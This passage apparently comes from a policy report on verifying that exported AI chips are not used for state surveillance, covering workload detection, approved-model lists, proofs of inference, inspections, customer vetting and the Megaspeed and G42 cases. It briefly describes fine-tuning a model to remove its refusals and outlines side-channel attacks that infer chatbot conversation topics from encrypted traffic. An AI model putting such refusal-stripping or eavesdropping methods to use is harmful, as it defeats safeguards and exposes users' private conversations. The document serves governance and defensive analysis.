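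- Correct alarms: 50 × 0.989 ≈ 49
- False alarms: 9,950 × 0.0306 ≈ 304
- Share of alarms that are correct: 49 ÷ (49 + 304) ≈ 14%

The detector would miss about one surveillance job, but investigators would investigate about six lawful jobs for every surveillance job. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.5% for half of the alarms to be correct.

A second test could help if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. If it also had the same error rates, about 84% of jobs that failed both would be surveillance. But the mistakes would probably be related. A hospital that failed the first test because it transcribes calls around the clock would probably fail the second for the same reason.

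Even these figures are optimistic, because they hold only if surveillance and lawful work produce different measurements. Suppose that 200 of the 9,950 lawful jobs also transcribe calls or match faces, and that a detector identifies these tasks perfectly. It would flag those 200 jobs along with the 50 surveillance jobs, so only 20% of its alarms would be correct. More accurate measurement could not raise that share if the computations were identical.

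An alarm could still be a reasonable basis for asking a customer a question, but it would be a poor one for cutting off a service or accusing a government.

### Permitting only approved models or declared jobs

An exporter could avoid guessing which models are for surveillance by listing the models the chips may run. The verifier computes a hash of each permitted model, a short string that changes if anyone alters the weights, and the operator must show that only models with matching hashes ran. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) describes a version of this idea for slowing the development of advanced AI, in which monitored chips may run only inference from permitted models. The verifier could repeat a sample of the computations or demand cryptographic proofs, and would also need to account for any computation the operator didn't declare.

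If the customer declares its jobs in advance, the verifier can check that the chips did only that work. Kimpson's comparison of supply currents is one such check, but it is still unknown whether every workload has a distinctive enough signature. Kimpson and colleagues also point out that a power meter can't by itself confirm that a declared job ran. The verifier could instead re-run some of the jobs in a data centre that all parties trust not to leak their secrets, an arrangement that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls "a tall order".

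Detecting undeclared work requires a separate check. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes fingerprinting all the data that enters and leaves a cluster, so that an operator would have to account for that data with declared jobs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes "compute accounting", in which an operator collects verifiable receipts for all its jobs and shows that they add up to the full capacity of its chips. An operator that runs only physics simulations could use this to prove that its chips did no AI work in a given month.

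The accounts would have to be very precise to rule out surveillance. If they were accurate to within 1% at a site with 35,000 chips, 350 chips' worth of work could go unexplained, which is more than the 250 needed to transcribe a million calls an hour.

These methods are still at the research stage, although an operator that serves the models itself could enforce a list of approved models fairly easily. A list would be most useful where the declared purpose is narrow. If a state said it wanted chips to train a national language model, the exporter could leave face recognition off the list. Running face recognition software on the chips would then be a violation, and no one would have to judge the state's motives.

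But a list can't separate the matched pairs. If any hospital at the site needed a speech model, the list would have to include it, and the security service could then use the same model with the same hash. Lui cautions against relying too heavily on inference-only verification even for its original purpose. Even if it worked perfectly, it would still let a ministry search messages with an approved model. The fingerprinting proposal also doesn't settle which jobs to allow or whether the declared jobs comply with the rules.

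An exporter could approve only models with built-in safeguards, such as a filter that blocks requests to rank people by political loyalty. The receipts described in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* could in principle confirm that the safeguards were present. But a filter can't do much to prevent the transcription of tapped calls, because the words spoken may be ordinary. A state could also fine-tune a model to remove its refusals, although the altered weights would no longer match the approved model's hash.

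### Proofs about a workload

A cryptographic proof lets someone check that a computation took place as described without repeating it. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents a system called FlashProve. A provider first publishes a commitment, which fixes the model it will use without revealing it. For each reply, the provider then produces a proof that the reply came from the committed model. The proof is "zero-knowledge", meaning the checker learns nothing about the model's weights.

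FlashProve works on a model with 400 billion parameters, but its proofs need roughly 72 to 94 times as much chip time as ordinary use of the model. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that one H100 chip can prove about 110 tokens a second and that checking one proof takes about 17 seconds. At that speed, a state that used 120 chips to read 500 million messages a day, as in the earlier estimate, would need about 10,500 H100s to prove all of the work. A verifier could reduce that number by demanding proofs for only a random sample of replies.

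The proof system in *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove a computation as to run it, and its proofs cover every token of a reply. The proofs are not zero-knowledge, so they suit auditors and models whose weights are already public. The provider also has to run a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. In one test, this version's first choice for the next token matched the original model's only 86.3% of the time.

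*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lets the provider run its normal software and checks only random samples of the computation. At the default settings, a provider could skip or replace almost half of the computation and still pass. Stricter settings add overhead. A proof also shows only that the provider holds a valid record of the computation, and doesn't show which chips did the work. A ministry could therefore produce valid proofs for a harmless chatbot while other chips at the site transcribed phone calls.

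These systems prove which model produced an answer, so they are little help when the lawful use and the surveillance use in a pair run on the same model. Checking one of Song's proofs also requires the request and the visible response. An outside checker would therefore need a ministry's actual messages, which the proof was supposed to make it unnecessary to read.

Proofs of other properties are more relevant. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that customers could use confidential computing to show that they had used or avoided a particular dataset, without revealing the data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also mentions proving that a developer did not train on a prohibited dataset, but says this needs more research before regulators could rely on it for AI chips. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers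 cryptographic proofs of training. In tests on models with up to 13 billion parameters, generating a proof for one short passage took up to 131 seconds, not counting the time to commit to the weights.

A similar proof could in principle cover a watch list. If a court signed every warrant electronically, a protected program could check that each face on the list has a valid signature, run the search only if all of them do, and report to the verifier only that the check succeeded. The verifier would learn that the list contained only people named in warrants, but not who they were.

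This would separate some of the pairs if the court was independent. If judges signed whatever the ministry sent them, the proof would be valid even if the list consisted of dissidents. The program also couldn't detect whether the police kept a second list on another machine, or whether officers arrested a person for the reason given in the warrant.

Ansari estimates that attested enclaves, the form of confidential computing that such a program would need, are two to three years from deployment for inference, and that proofs of inference need perhaps five to ten years. The second estimate may already be too pessimistic, since Anthropic released FlashProve less than two months after Ansari's paper. Ansari also found that none of the 20 mechanisms in the study was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the system itself, which is more discouraging for export controls.

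### Inspection by a trusted party

The most direct method is to let an inspector examine the content, including the watch list, the instructions given to a language model, a sample of the recordings, and the records of who received the results. If a ministry were using a model to sort posts into "loyal" and "critical", the inspector could easily tell from the model's instructions alone.

An inspector could keep the work manageable by checking a random sample of the watch list. If 1% of the people on the list were activists, a sample of 300 entries would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. The inspector would still have to recognise that person as an activist, and a photograph or an embedding doesn't show this. Local journalists and human-rights groups could help, but they might have to compile a list of dissidents to compare with the state's, which would endanger the people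 on it if the police obtained it. A protected program could compare the two lists and release only the number of matches.

The operator would also have to provide a genuine sample. A ministry could keep a clean database for inspectors and a real one for its officers. Fingerprints of all the data that entered the cluster would make this harder, because the clean database wouldn't match the record. The fingerprints would not cover searches run outside the cluster.

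Auditors already inspect confidential records in other fields, and OpenAI has identified users' purposes by reading their prompts. But no published export condition gives an outsider a right to examine a security agency's data for signs of repression. It is also unclear which auditor the exporter and the host state would both accept. The exporter's officials might pass what they saw to their intelligence services, while the host state would probably choose someone unlikely to find anything. Both might accept a respected international body, but few governments would open secret police files to one in return for chips they can already buy without doing so.

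Even an inspector with full access on one day could not verify how a system would be used later. The inspector could confirm that a hospital's transcripts contained only medical calls, but not that the police would never ask for them.

### The privacy cost of inspecting content

Inspection would expose citizens' data to another party. The people in the recordings did not consent to the state collecting their data or to an inspector seeing it. Ansari notes that monitoring individual queries affects users' privacy much more directly than monitoring training runs does. O'Gara and colleagues warn that monitoring mechanisms built into hardware could give governments new means of surveillance.

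An inspector limited to encrypted traffic could still learn what people are writing about from the traffic's patterns. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes an attack on chatbots that send their answers a few words at a time. A trained classifier uses the sizes and timing of the encrypted packets to infer whether a conversation is about a chosen sensitive topic. For most of the models tested, the classifier scored above 98% on a measure that combines the share of target conversations it finds with the share of its alarms that are correct.

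Other attacks reveal more than a conversation's topic. *NetEcho* (2025) uses the number and length of the tokens in each packet to help recover entire conversations. A survey, *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), also describes attacks based on response time. One of them exploits the faster replies to prompts that resemble earlier ones. Cloud operators and inspectors could therefore learn private information from records that are supposed to contain none.

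This evidence comes from chatbots. It doesn't show that anyone could reconstruct a phone call from a chip's power draw measured once a second, and it doesn't give verifiers an easy way to detect surveillance by a ministry. The attack in *Whisper Leak* depends on long answers that arrive in pieces, but a system that labels millions of posts can return one word per post, or a single file at the end of the day.

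One reply to the privacy objection is that the state already has the data, so an inspector who hears 50 recordings may add little to the harm done by a security service that keeps millions. This reply is reasonable for a secret police archive, but not for the files of other tenants of the same cloud, which the state may not have. A foreign inspector could also lose the data or misuse it in ways that the original agency could not.

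Inspectors could limit the exposure of private data by starting with instructions, watch lists and records of who received the results, and listening to recordings only if those raised suspicion. A list of 10,000 targets would expose far fewer people than an archive of everyone's calls, and it would be better evidence of the surveillance's purpose. A protected program could do some of the checking and release only a yes or no, but someone would still have to decide what it looks for, and side channels might leak more than the answer.

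Limiting inspections to security agencies and their contractors would spare ordinary tenants and avoid most of the false alarms in the hypothetical example. But the operator would have to know which of its customers were security agencies.

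## What does vetting customers establish, and can shell companies defeat it?

An operator can find out which of its customers are security agencies only by vetting them, which means checking who each customer is, who owns it and what it wants the compute for. This process, often called "know your customer", works fairly well on honest customers. A shell company, which exists on paper but does little business of its own, may get past it for a year or more. But a state that wants chips for domestic repression may not need a shell, because its interior ministry can often buy or rent them under its own name.

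### From a name to a purpose

Vetting starts with identity. The supplier or operator collects registration papers, an address and payment details, and checks that the company exists and that the person signing has authority to act for it. These checks catch invented companies, but not a real company registered last month to buy on another party's behalf.

The checker next tries to identify the customer's beneficial owners, the people or bodies that ultimately own or control it. This involves tracing the shares upwards, perhaps from the customer to a holding company, then to a fund and finally to a person or a state. Some countries publish who owns companies but others keep it secret, so the checker may not be able to trace ownership all the way. Control can also come from rights other than shares, such as a right to appoint the directors.

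The customer then says what it will use the chips for. The checker has no other evidence of this at this point, but can judge whether the stated use is plausible. For example, a logistics firm with 40 employees has little use for thousands of AI chips.

Export lawyers call a fact that doesn't fit the customer's account a red flag. A single red flag rarely proves anything, but it obliges the supplier to ask more questions before shipping.

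Finally, the checks have to be repeated, because owners, tenants and uses change. An operator can do this whenever a contract comes up for renewal, but a chipmaker that has sold its chips outright can do little except refuse the next order.

### Four American instruments

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and their beneficial owners, defined as anyone who held at least 25% of the customer or had substantial control over it. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to do the same. The department does not appear to have issued a final version. The rule would have been of limited use against repression, because an interior ministry that gave its real name would have passed the identity check.

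Under the validated end-user programme for data centres, which dates from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), officials vet a foreign data centre once, and exporters can then ship to it without applying for a licence each time. Applicants may have to give detailed information about their own customers (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). Other criteria include assurances from the host government and the operator's consent to on-site reviews by American officials (WTTL, *Data Center Validated End User Program*).

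The programme has also had a human-rights test. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, a copy of the programme's guidelines from August 2026, calls for a credible plan to respect human rights or a record of having done so. That wording covers two categories of end user from the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule. BIS formally rescinded most of that rule in November 2026, so the test may no longer apply. The test also assessed the data-centre company rather than its customers, so a company with a clean record could still rent chips to a police force that abuses human rights.

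The third instrument is guidance that the Bureau of Industry and Security issued on 13 May 2025 to help companies spot the diversion of AI chips to China. According to Mondaq, its warning signs include:

- a customer that never bought such chips before October 2022
- vague answers about the parent company
- no apparent need for so much computing
- an address close to that of a restricted party.

The law firm Reed Smith adds sudden jumps in orders, residential addresses and data centres without adequate equipment to the warning signs. Under the guidance, suppliers should also check when a customer was incorporated and who owns it, as Digital Policy Alert notes. According to A&O Shearman, another law firm, they should get a written statement that the data centre can run the servers, and then visit it or send a certified auditor. They should also find out whether the site can support more than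 10 megawatts of such servers.

These checks are suited to vetting large buyers. An Nvidia H100 uses very roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, so 10 megawatts would run about 7,000 of them. The 250 chips that could transcribe a million phone calls an hour would need about a thirtieth of those 10 megawatts, and an order of that size wouldn't look like a sudden jump for most cloud companies.

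The fourth instrument is an ownership rule. Until September 2025, the Entity List did not automatically cover the subsidiaries of the organisations on it. BIS then extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed parties, counting their shares together. A company owned 30% by one listed firm and 20% by another was therefore restricted. A company whose only listed owner held 49% fell below the threshold, although that stake was still a warning sign.

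The rule was in force for about six weeks. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it for a year in November 2025, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027. For now, a supplier that discovers that a listed surveillance company owns a customer does not need a licence for that reason alone.

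### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International, a Singapore cloud company, became Nvidia's largest buyer in South-East Asia. American officials suspect that it diverted chips to China. The case is the fullest public test of whether vetting can identify who is behind a customer's corporate structure, although no public reports have linked it to domestic surveillance.

Drawing on investigations by the New York Times and Bloomberg, Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant* traces Megaspeed to 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company that set up an offshore entity in Singapore, reportedly with money from the Chinese government. Megaspeed took its present form in 2023 and bought as much as $2 billion of Nvidia chips through Aivres Systems, an American subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese server maker already under US sanctions. Nvidia was therefore at least one step removed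 from the customer, as it is in most of its data-centre sales. In a letter to the Commerce Department, Senator Tom Cotton (2025) put the purchases at nearly 2% of Nvidia's worldwide data-centre sales in the previous year.

BIS officials who visited a Megaspeed site in Malaysia in late 2024 reportedly found Nvidia servers still in shipping crates when they should have been running. Reporters later found a nearly empty office in Singapore and a small Malaysian storefront with no engineers, and they traced Megaspeed's ownership to shell companies in Shanghai. The few employees said they rarely saw the company's executives, according to Cotton.

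Officials also noticed that Megaspeed had imported more hardware than its disclosed data centres seemed able to hold, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*, which draws on Bloomberg's investigation. The check is simple arithmetic. If a chip and its share of the server cost $35,000, then $2 billion buys about 57,000 chips, which need about 80 megawatts. If the buyer's known buildings can supply only 40 megawatts (an invented figure, not Megaspeed's), half the chips must be in storage, at an undisclosed site or in somebody else's hands. The comparison is valuable because it uses customs records, which the customer doesn't write.

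The American and Singaporean governments have confirmed parts of the story. In a joint statement summarised in *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026), the US Commerce and Justice departments say that investigators asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no-sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed its then chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026).

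On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced that it was adding Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, citing a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the rule does not say any diversion took place.

The central allegation remains unproved. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) found no public charges or court filings as of 1 December. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said the authorities there had released Alice Huang because they had no basis to prosecute her, but were still investigating Megaspeed, as reported in AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). Megaspeed says it complies with US export controls.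 It has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A census could settle whether chips are missing, but it would not by itself show who had been using the remaining ones.

#### Nvidia's own checks

Nvidia said in 2025 that its staff had visited Megaspeed's sites and that it had found no evidence of diversion. That may be true of the chips they saw, but the suspicion was about chips that appeared in import records and that nobody could locate.

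Nvidia also had a commercial interest in the answer. In March 2026 Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren argued in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) that BIS could no longer base licences on assurances from executives with a financial stake in the outcome. They quoted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying in May 2025 that there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion. The government later said that investigators had asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed records that same month.

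A supplier's finding about a customer carries less weight when the supplier's chief executive has a personal tie to the customer's management. If the tie is undisclosed, outsiders can't take it into account when they judge the supplier's assurances.

The independence of the official inquiry is also disputed. According to Public Trust Tracker's summary of a New York Times report, unnamed officials said Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators in August 2025 with permission from a senior Commerce Department official. The department says it acted "strictly by the book".

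### The signs that exposed suspected fronts

Megaspeed's structure averted suspicion only briefly, but it delayed action against the company. Megaspeed took shape in 2023, and American officials were investigating it in 2024. Nvidia kept selling to it until June 2025, and it was not blacklisted until November 2026.

In a March 2026 indictment, prosecutors allege a more elaborate scheme by three people linked to the server maker Supermicro, including a co-founder. The defendants allegedly conspired to send about $510 million of servers with restricted Nvidia chips to China, using shell companies and overseas fronts to hide the real users. Malaysia's imports of such processors had already risen by more than 3,000% in a single year, according to the senators' letter, a possible sign of a wider problem in the region.

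Smugglers and security agencies would leave different traces, however, because only the smugglers have to move the hardware.

| Warning sign | Possible innocent explanation | Would a front for domestic surveillance show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Very large orders from a new company | A fast-growing market | Probably not, unless it analyses video on a large scale |
| Imports exceed known data-centre capacity | Sites that the company hasn't announced | No, if it runs the chips at the declared site |
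| Servers still in crates | A building that isn't ready | No, since it would be using them |
| Hardly any staff or offices | Contractors run the site | Quite possibly |
| Owners who are hard to trace | An ordinary investment structure | Possibly, though the trail might end at the state itself |

The two signs most likely to carry over are an empty office and an obscure owner, and neither shows what the company does. An investigator who followed them to an interior ministry would have identified the user but would still need evidence of what the ministry used the compute for.

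There seems to be no documented case of a state using a shell company to obtain AI chips for domestic surveillance. That may be because it rarely happens or because nobody has been looking. The known cases of misuse didn't involve shell companies. Unit 8200 kept its archive in subscriptions that Microsoft could connect to the Israeli defence ministry, and the police in Urumqi got their machines from Sugon, a prominent supercomputer maker.

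### When the buyer is allowed to buy

The American rules are mostly designed to find a forbidden party, usually Chinese, behind an acceptable one. If an Emirati ministry wants to track dissidents, vetting may find no forbidden party, because the ministry is a real, state-owned body and "public safety" accurately describes its work. The ministry also doesn't need a licence under the July 2026 rule.

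G42, the Emirati firm building the Abu Dhabi campus, shows how little ownership can reveal in such a system. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser. G42 has a stake in M42, which runs hospitals, and a majority stake in Presight, a data-analysis company listed on the Abu Dhabi stock exchange. Someone who traced either company's shares would find G42 but would not learn which of the two works for the police.

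Presight sells to police forces. It markets software to them that combines large amounts of data, as a way to prevent crime and speed up investigations. Those are ordinary aims of policing, and selling such products is not evidence of repression. But an exporter would want to know more about a customer like Presight, starting with which agencies use the software, on whose data and under what legal authority.

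The July rule names G42 and its cloud business Core42 but not Presight, so Presight seems to need its own licence or approval to receive advanced chips. It could probably still rent capacity from Core42 without BIS approval. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley, BIS has held since 2009 that supplying computing capacity over a network is not an export. A new rule narrows that position only for customers from certain countries, which do not include the UAE.

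#### ToTok

G42 also had a link to ToTok, a free messaging app that became popular in the UAE in 2019, when the country blocked calls on most rival apps. That December the New York Times reported, citing American officials familiar with a classified assessment, that the Emirati government used ToTok to follow its users' conversations, movements and contacts. The newspaper said the company behind the app, Breej Holding, was probably a front for DarkMatter, an Emirati cyber-intelligence firm. Apple and Google removed ToTok from their app stores.

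The Associated Press then reported that company records listed G42 as ToTok's sole registered shareholder, and that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, had run a DarkMatter subsidiary. ToTok's co-founder, Giacomo Ziani, told the AP that the app was not a spying tool and that he had not known about any such connections. No court appears to have tested the spying allegation, which rests largely on intelligence that the public cannot examine.

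In the ToTok case, reporters traced the corporate connections from a share register and executives' careers, without needing to see anyone's servers. A diligent supplier could have done the same, which is encouraging for vetting. The shareholding links G42 to an app that American officials considered a surveillance tool, but it does not show that G42 took part in surveillance or would use Nvidia chips for it.

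The reporting was public for years before the Commerce Department approved G42's chip purchases, so a hidden owner doesn't explain the approval. Officials may have discounted the allegation, judged that other interests outweighed it, or considered only the risk from China.

#### Asking whom a customer serves

An exporter worried about repression would have to ask who a company works for as well as who owns it. BIS's unfinished 2024 proposal on "foreign-security end users" did this by including contractors and data centres that worked for the police. A licence form could include a list of the applicant's and its affiliates' contracts with police, intelligence agencies and interior ministries. Public tenders, company accounts and marketing brochures would help to check the list. Associated Press reporters used similar material to trace American technology to Chinese police.

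A false answer would at least be a violation that officials could punish. At present, a supplier can learn that its customer serves a secret police force and have no specific duty to stop. American law does forbid "self-blinding", or deliberately avoiding unwelcome information. As the senators' letter notes, the regulations count awareness of a high probability as knowledge, and officials can infer that awareness from wilful avoidance. But a supplier that knows about a use commits a violation only if a rule or licence condition restricts that use.

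Such questions would also flag many lawful suppliers. A firm that maintains the emergency-call system has a police contract, and so may the company that runs the ministry's payroll. The exporter could use the list to decide where to look more closely, but refusing every company on it would cut off much ordinary government work.

### Resale and subletting

Vetting normally stops at the customer who signs the contract. If that customer resells the computing or uses it to serve someone else, the final user may never deal with the operator. The May 2025 guidance covers one version of this problem. According to Mondaq, it lists as a warning sign that a cloud provider cannot affirm that its own customers are headquartered outside China.

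The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned that concern into a licence requirement with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power, directly or indirectly, to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China. Suppliers and data centres must investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners. The rule also formally ended the unenforced worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips and introduced one for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion.

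Three features of the rule would also be useful against domestic repression. It covers indirect access, so using a reseller does not remove the obligation. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule also applies if a data centre starts serving restricted customers after the chips arrive. This gives operators a reason to repeat their checks. Finally, the rule adds up the computing a customer uses across linked data centres, which makes it harder to stay under the limit by splitting the work.

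The limit is too high to catch most surveillance. BIS measures computing in "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each value it processes. An A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit values, so its total processing performance is about 5,000. The threshold of 12 million therefore equals about 2,400 A100s, or 760 of the faster H100s. The speech system with 250 A100s would be at about a tenth of the limit. Continuous video analysis for a large city would probably exceed it.

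The rule's background section justifies the rule by citing threats to the United States, such as weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation, and does not mention how governments treat their own citizens. An Emirati reseller whose customer is an Emirati police force is outside the rule's scope. The rule could apply to a Chinese surveillance contractor renting chips in Malaysia, but that would be because of where the contractor is headquartered, not because it does surveillance.

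BIS did make one distinction by purpose. The licence requirement doesn't apply to commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts a user sees next. Operators that rely on this exemption will have to judge whether a customer's description of its work is true, which could teach them something about checking declared uses.

An operator could use its contracts to find domestic users behind a reseller. The contracts would require each reseller to identify any police, intelligence or interior-ministry customers, impose the same duty on its own resellers, and accept suspension for false answers. A company that runs a city's camera platform on rented chips would then have to disclose that officers use the results, even though the police rented no chips themselves.

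Such a clause's effectiveness would depend on the operator's willingness to enforce it. Microsoft, whose agreement with G42 provides for financial penalties and arbitration, could plausibly enforce it in the environments it runs. Core42, however, would have to enforce it against its own parent company's customers and perhaps against the state's security agencies. If G42 and Core42 apply to keep their favoured status beyond April 2027, BIS could ask them for a list of their security-agency tenants, though the July rule doesn't require BIS to ask.

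## What can inspectors find in a data centre?

An operator's list of security-agency tenants is unverified until somebody compares it with the machines and records on site. The American government makes such comparisons through end-use checks. It does a few before deciding on a licence, to see whether the buyer is genuine, and most after delivery, to see whether the goods arrived and how the buyer uses them. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Officer (ECO) Program*, officers may also check goods that needed no licence, so they may still inspect the Emirati government's chips after the July rule.

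### Access and notice

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) describes how a check works. Analysts choose a shipment using licence files, shipping records and intelligence, then notify the foreign government, the company or both. An export control officer, usually a BIS agent based at an American embassy or consulate, arranges a date, visits the site, collects evidence and recommends one of three ratings:

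- **Favourable:** the user is complying with the licence and the regulations.
- **Unfavourable:** there are signs of a violation, such as diversion or unauthorised use.
- **Unverified:** the officer couldn't complete the check, for example because the company refused access or the officer couldn't find it.

Advance notice of an inspection is more useful for hiding what chips were used for than for hiding the chips themselves. Moving 10,000 chips out of a building takes days and many lorries, but a tenant can stop a job and delete its files in minutes. Surprise visits would reduce this problem, but an officer needs the host state's permission to work on its territory and the operator's permission to enter the building.

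Exporters can sometimes force a state to allow checks. In 2022 BIS announced that it could move a company to the Entity List if a check remained blocked for 60 days. China had allowed no checks for more than two years, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024), but BIS completed over 130 there in the following year. The threat presumably worked because Chinese companies wanted to keep buying American goods. It would be weaker against a state that already had all the chips it needed.

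States that admit inspectors, including the United States, also restrict them. When international inspectors visit American chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the US Bureau of Industry and Security sends "host teams" to protect the companies' trade secrets. These teams managed 14 inspections in 2023, according to the bureau's *FY 2023 Annual Report*. A host state could reasonably want similar protection for a data centre that holds hospital records, but its escorts could also keep inspectors away from the interior ministry's servers.

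### The inspection, step by step

Inspectors working under existing international agreements start with a tour, then draw up a plan, examine the equipment and review the records, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024). The table applies a similar sequence to a data centre. Its entries on consent are inferences, because no published agreement sets out such an inspection for exported AI chips.

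| Step | Questions it helps with | What the host state must allow | What the operator must allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touring the site | Where | Entry for foreign officials | Access to every hall |
| Counting chips and matching serial numbers | Where | Nothing further | Opening racks, perhaps shutting down servers |
| Comparing power and cooling with declared equipment | Where; what kind, roughly | Release of the utility's readings, if the state owns the utility | Access to meters and pipes |
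| Reading job logs and customer lists | Who; what kind | Release of records that secrecy laws may cover | Access to its records |
| Sampling stored software | What kind; sometimes purpose | The same, including for security agencies | Copies of files, plus the tenant's keys if it encrypts them |
| Interviewing staff | All four | Private conversations without reprisals | Time with staff, without managers present |

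The inspector first checks the serial numbers on the machines against the supplier's list. At 72 chips to a rack, 35,000 GB300s fill about 486 racks. If reading the labels in each rack takes ten minutes, one inspector needs 81 hours, or about two working weeks. Labels on the outside of a server can be false, and reading the number on the chip itself may require shutting the server down. Software can list every chip's number in seconds, but the operator controls that software.

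*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that power readings can reveal undeclared chips. At full load, 10,000 H100s need about 14 megawatts, or roughly 1.4 kilowatts each. If a site with 10,000 declared H100s draws 20 megawatts, the inspector can ask what is using the other six, which could power about 4,300 more chips. The cooling system provides a second measurement, because nearly all the electricity becomes heat. Removing 14 megawatts of heat takes around 300 litres of water a second if the water warms by about 10°C. But 250 extra chips, enough to transcribe a million calls an hour, would add only 2.5% to the load, which ordinary variation could hide. A low reading doesn't prove that chips are missing, since idle chips draw much less power.

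Customer lists and job logs can show who used the machines and roughly what for. The inspector can check these records against others that are harder to change. If the log shows a hall idle at night but the utility's meter shows it at full power, the log is wrong. A customer list that leaves out a ministry may conflict with invoices, network bills or the visitor register.

The inspector samples the software by copying files from randomly chosen servers and comparing their hashes with those of the declared programs. Finding a face-matching program on servers declared for weather forecasting would be a strong lead. However, a tenant can encrypt its disks, or load its software over the network each time a server starts and leave nothing on the disks.

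Technicians may know things that are not in the records, such as which hall the police use, who comes to repair the machines and what the users complain about. Their answers can be relevant to all four questions, although a technician who replaces failed chips may not know what those chips were computing.

### How much BIS can check

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*. All but 54 took place after shipment. Officers stationed abroad made about 88% of the checks. BIS had 12 such officers in June 2025, which its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) called "far too few". That works out at about 135 checks per officer, or more than one every two working days, on controlled goods of every kind.

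Kessler (2026), the head of BIS, says in *FY27 BIS Budget* that the number of enforcement officials overseas had reached 25 by July 2026, and asks Congress for enough money to raise it to 65. The two counts may not cover exactly the same jobs. BIS's public list of posts still shows eleven officers and an analyst, with one office in the Gulf, in Dubai, and none in Saudi Arabia. Dozens of countries had no assigned officer in 2025, according to a proposed amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026).

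BIS's 2025 report doesn't give the share of checks with unfavourable results, but the inspector general's audit gives it for 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. BIS rated 38 of them (5.6%) unfavourable and another 94 (13.9%) unverified. BIS cites the combined figure of almost 20% as evidence that its checks are effective. Since analysts had deliberately picked risky shipments, the figure can't be applied to exports in general, or to AI chips.

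The 70,000 GB300s that G42 and Humain may together buy would fill nearly 1,000 racks. One officer would need about four weeks to read every label once, enough time to complete ten checks at the 2025 rate. BIS could therefore count the chips at a few large sites every year only if it gave up much of its other work or hired many more people.

More officers would not fix poor follow-up. BIS selected 642 of 9.35 million exports to China and Hong Kong for post-shipment checks between fiscal years 2020 and 2024, about one in 14,600. BIS objected to a similar comparison in the Russia audit because most American exports fall outside its authority. But the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) also found that 99 of the 642 checks were still open after months or years and that officers had never carried out 23 of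 them, problems that BIS's managers learned about from the auditors.

Records are another weakness. In the Russia audit, 111 of the 157 files auditors examined lacked supporting documents in BIS's main system. For seven of them, staff could not find any documents, including the officer's report of the visit. Inspectors need those documents to tell whether chips have moved since the last visit.

### Checking 200 chips out of 10,000

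Inspectors can save time by checking a random sample. Suppose a site should have 10,000 chips, of which 50 are missing or misused, and the inspector picks 200 serial numbers at random. The chance of picking none of the 50 is:

(9,950 ÷ 10,000) × (9,949 ÷ 9,999) × … × (9,751 ÷ 9,801) ≈ 0.36

The inspector therefore has about a 64% chance of picking at least one. Raising that to 95% would take a sample of about 580 chips.

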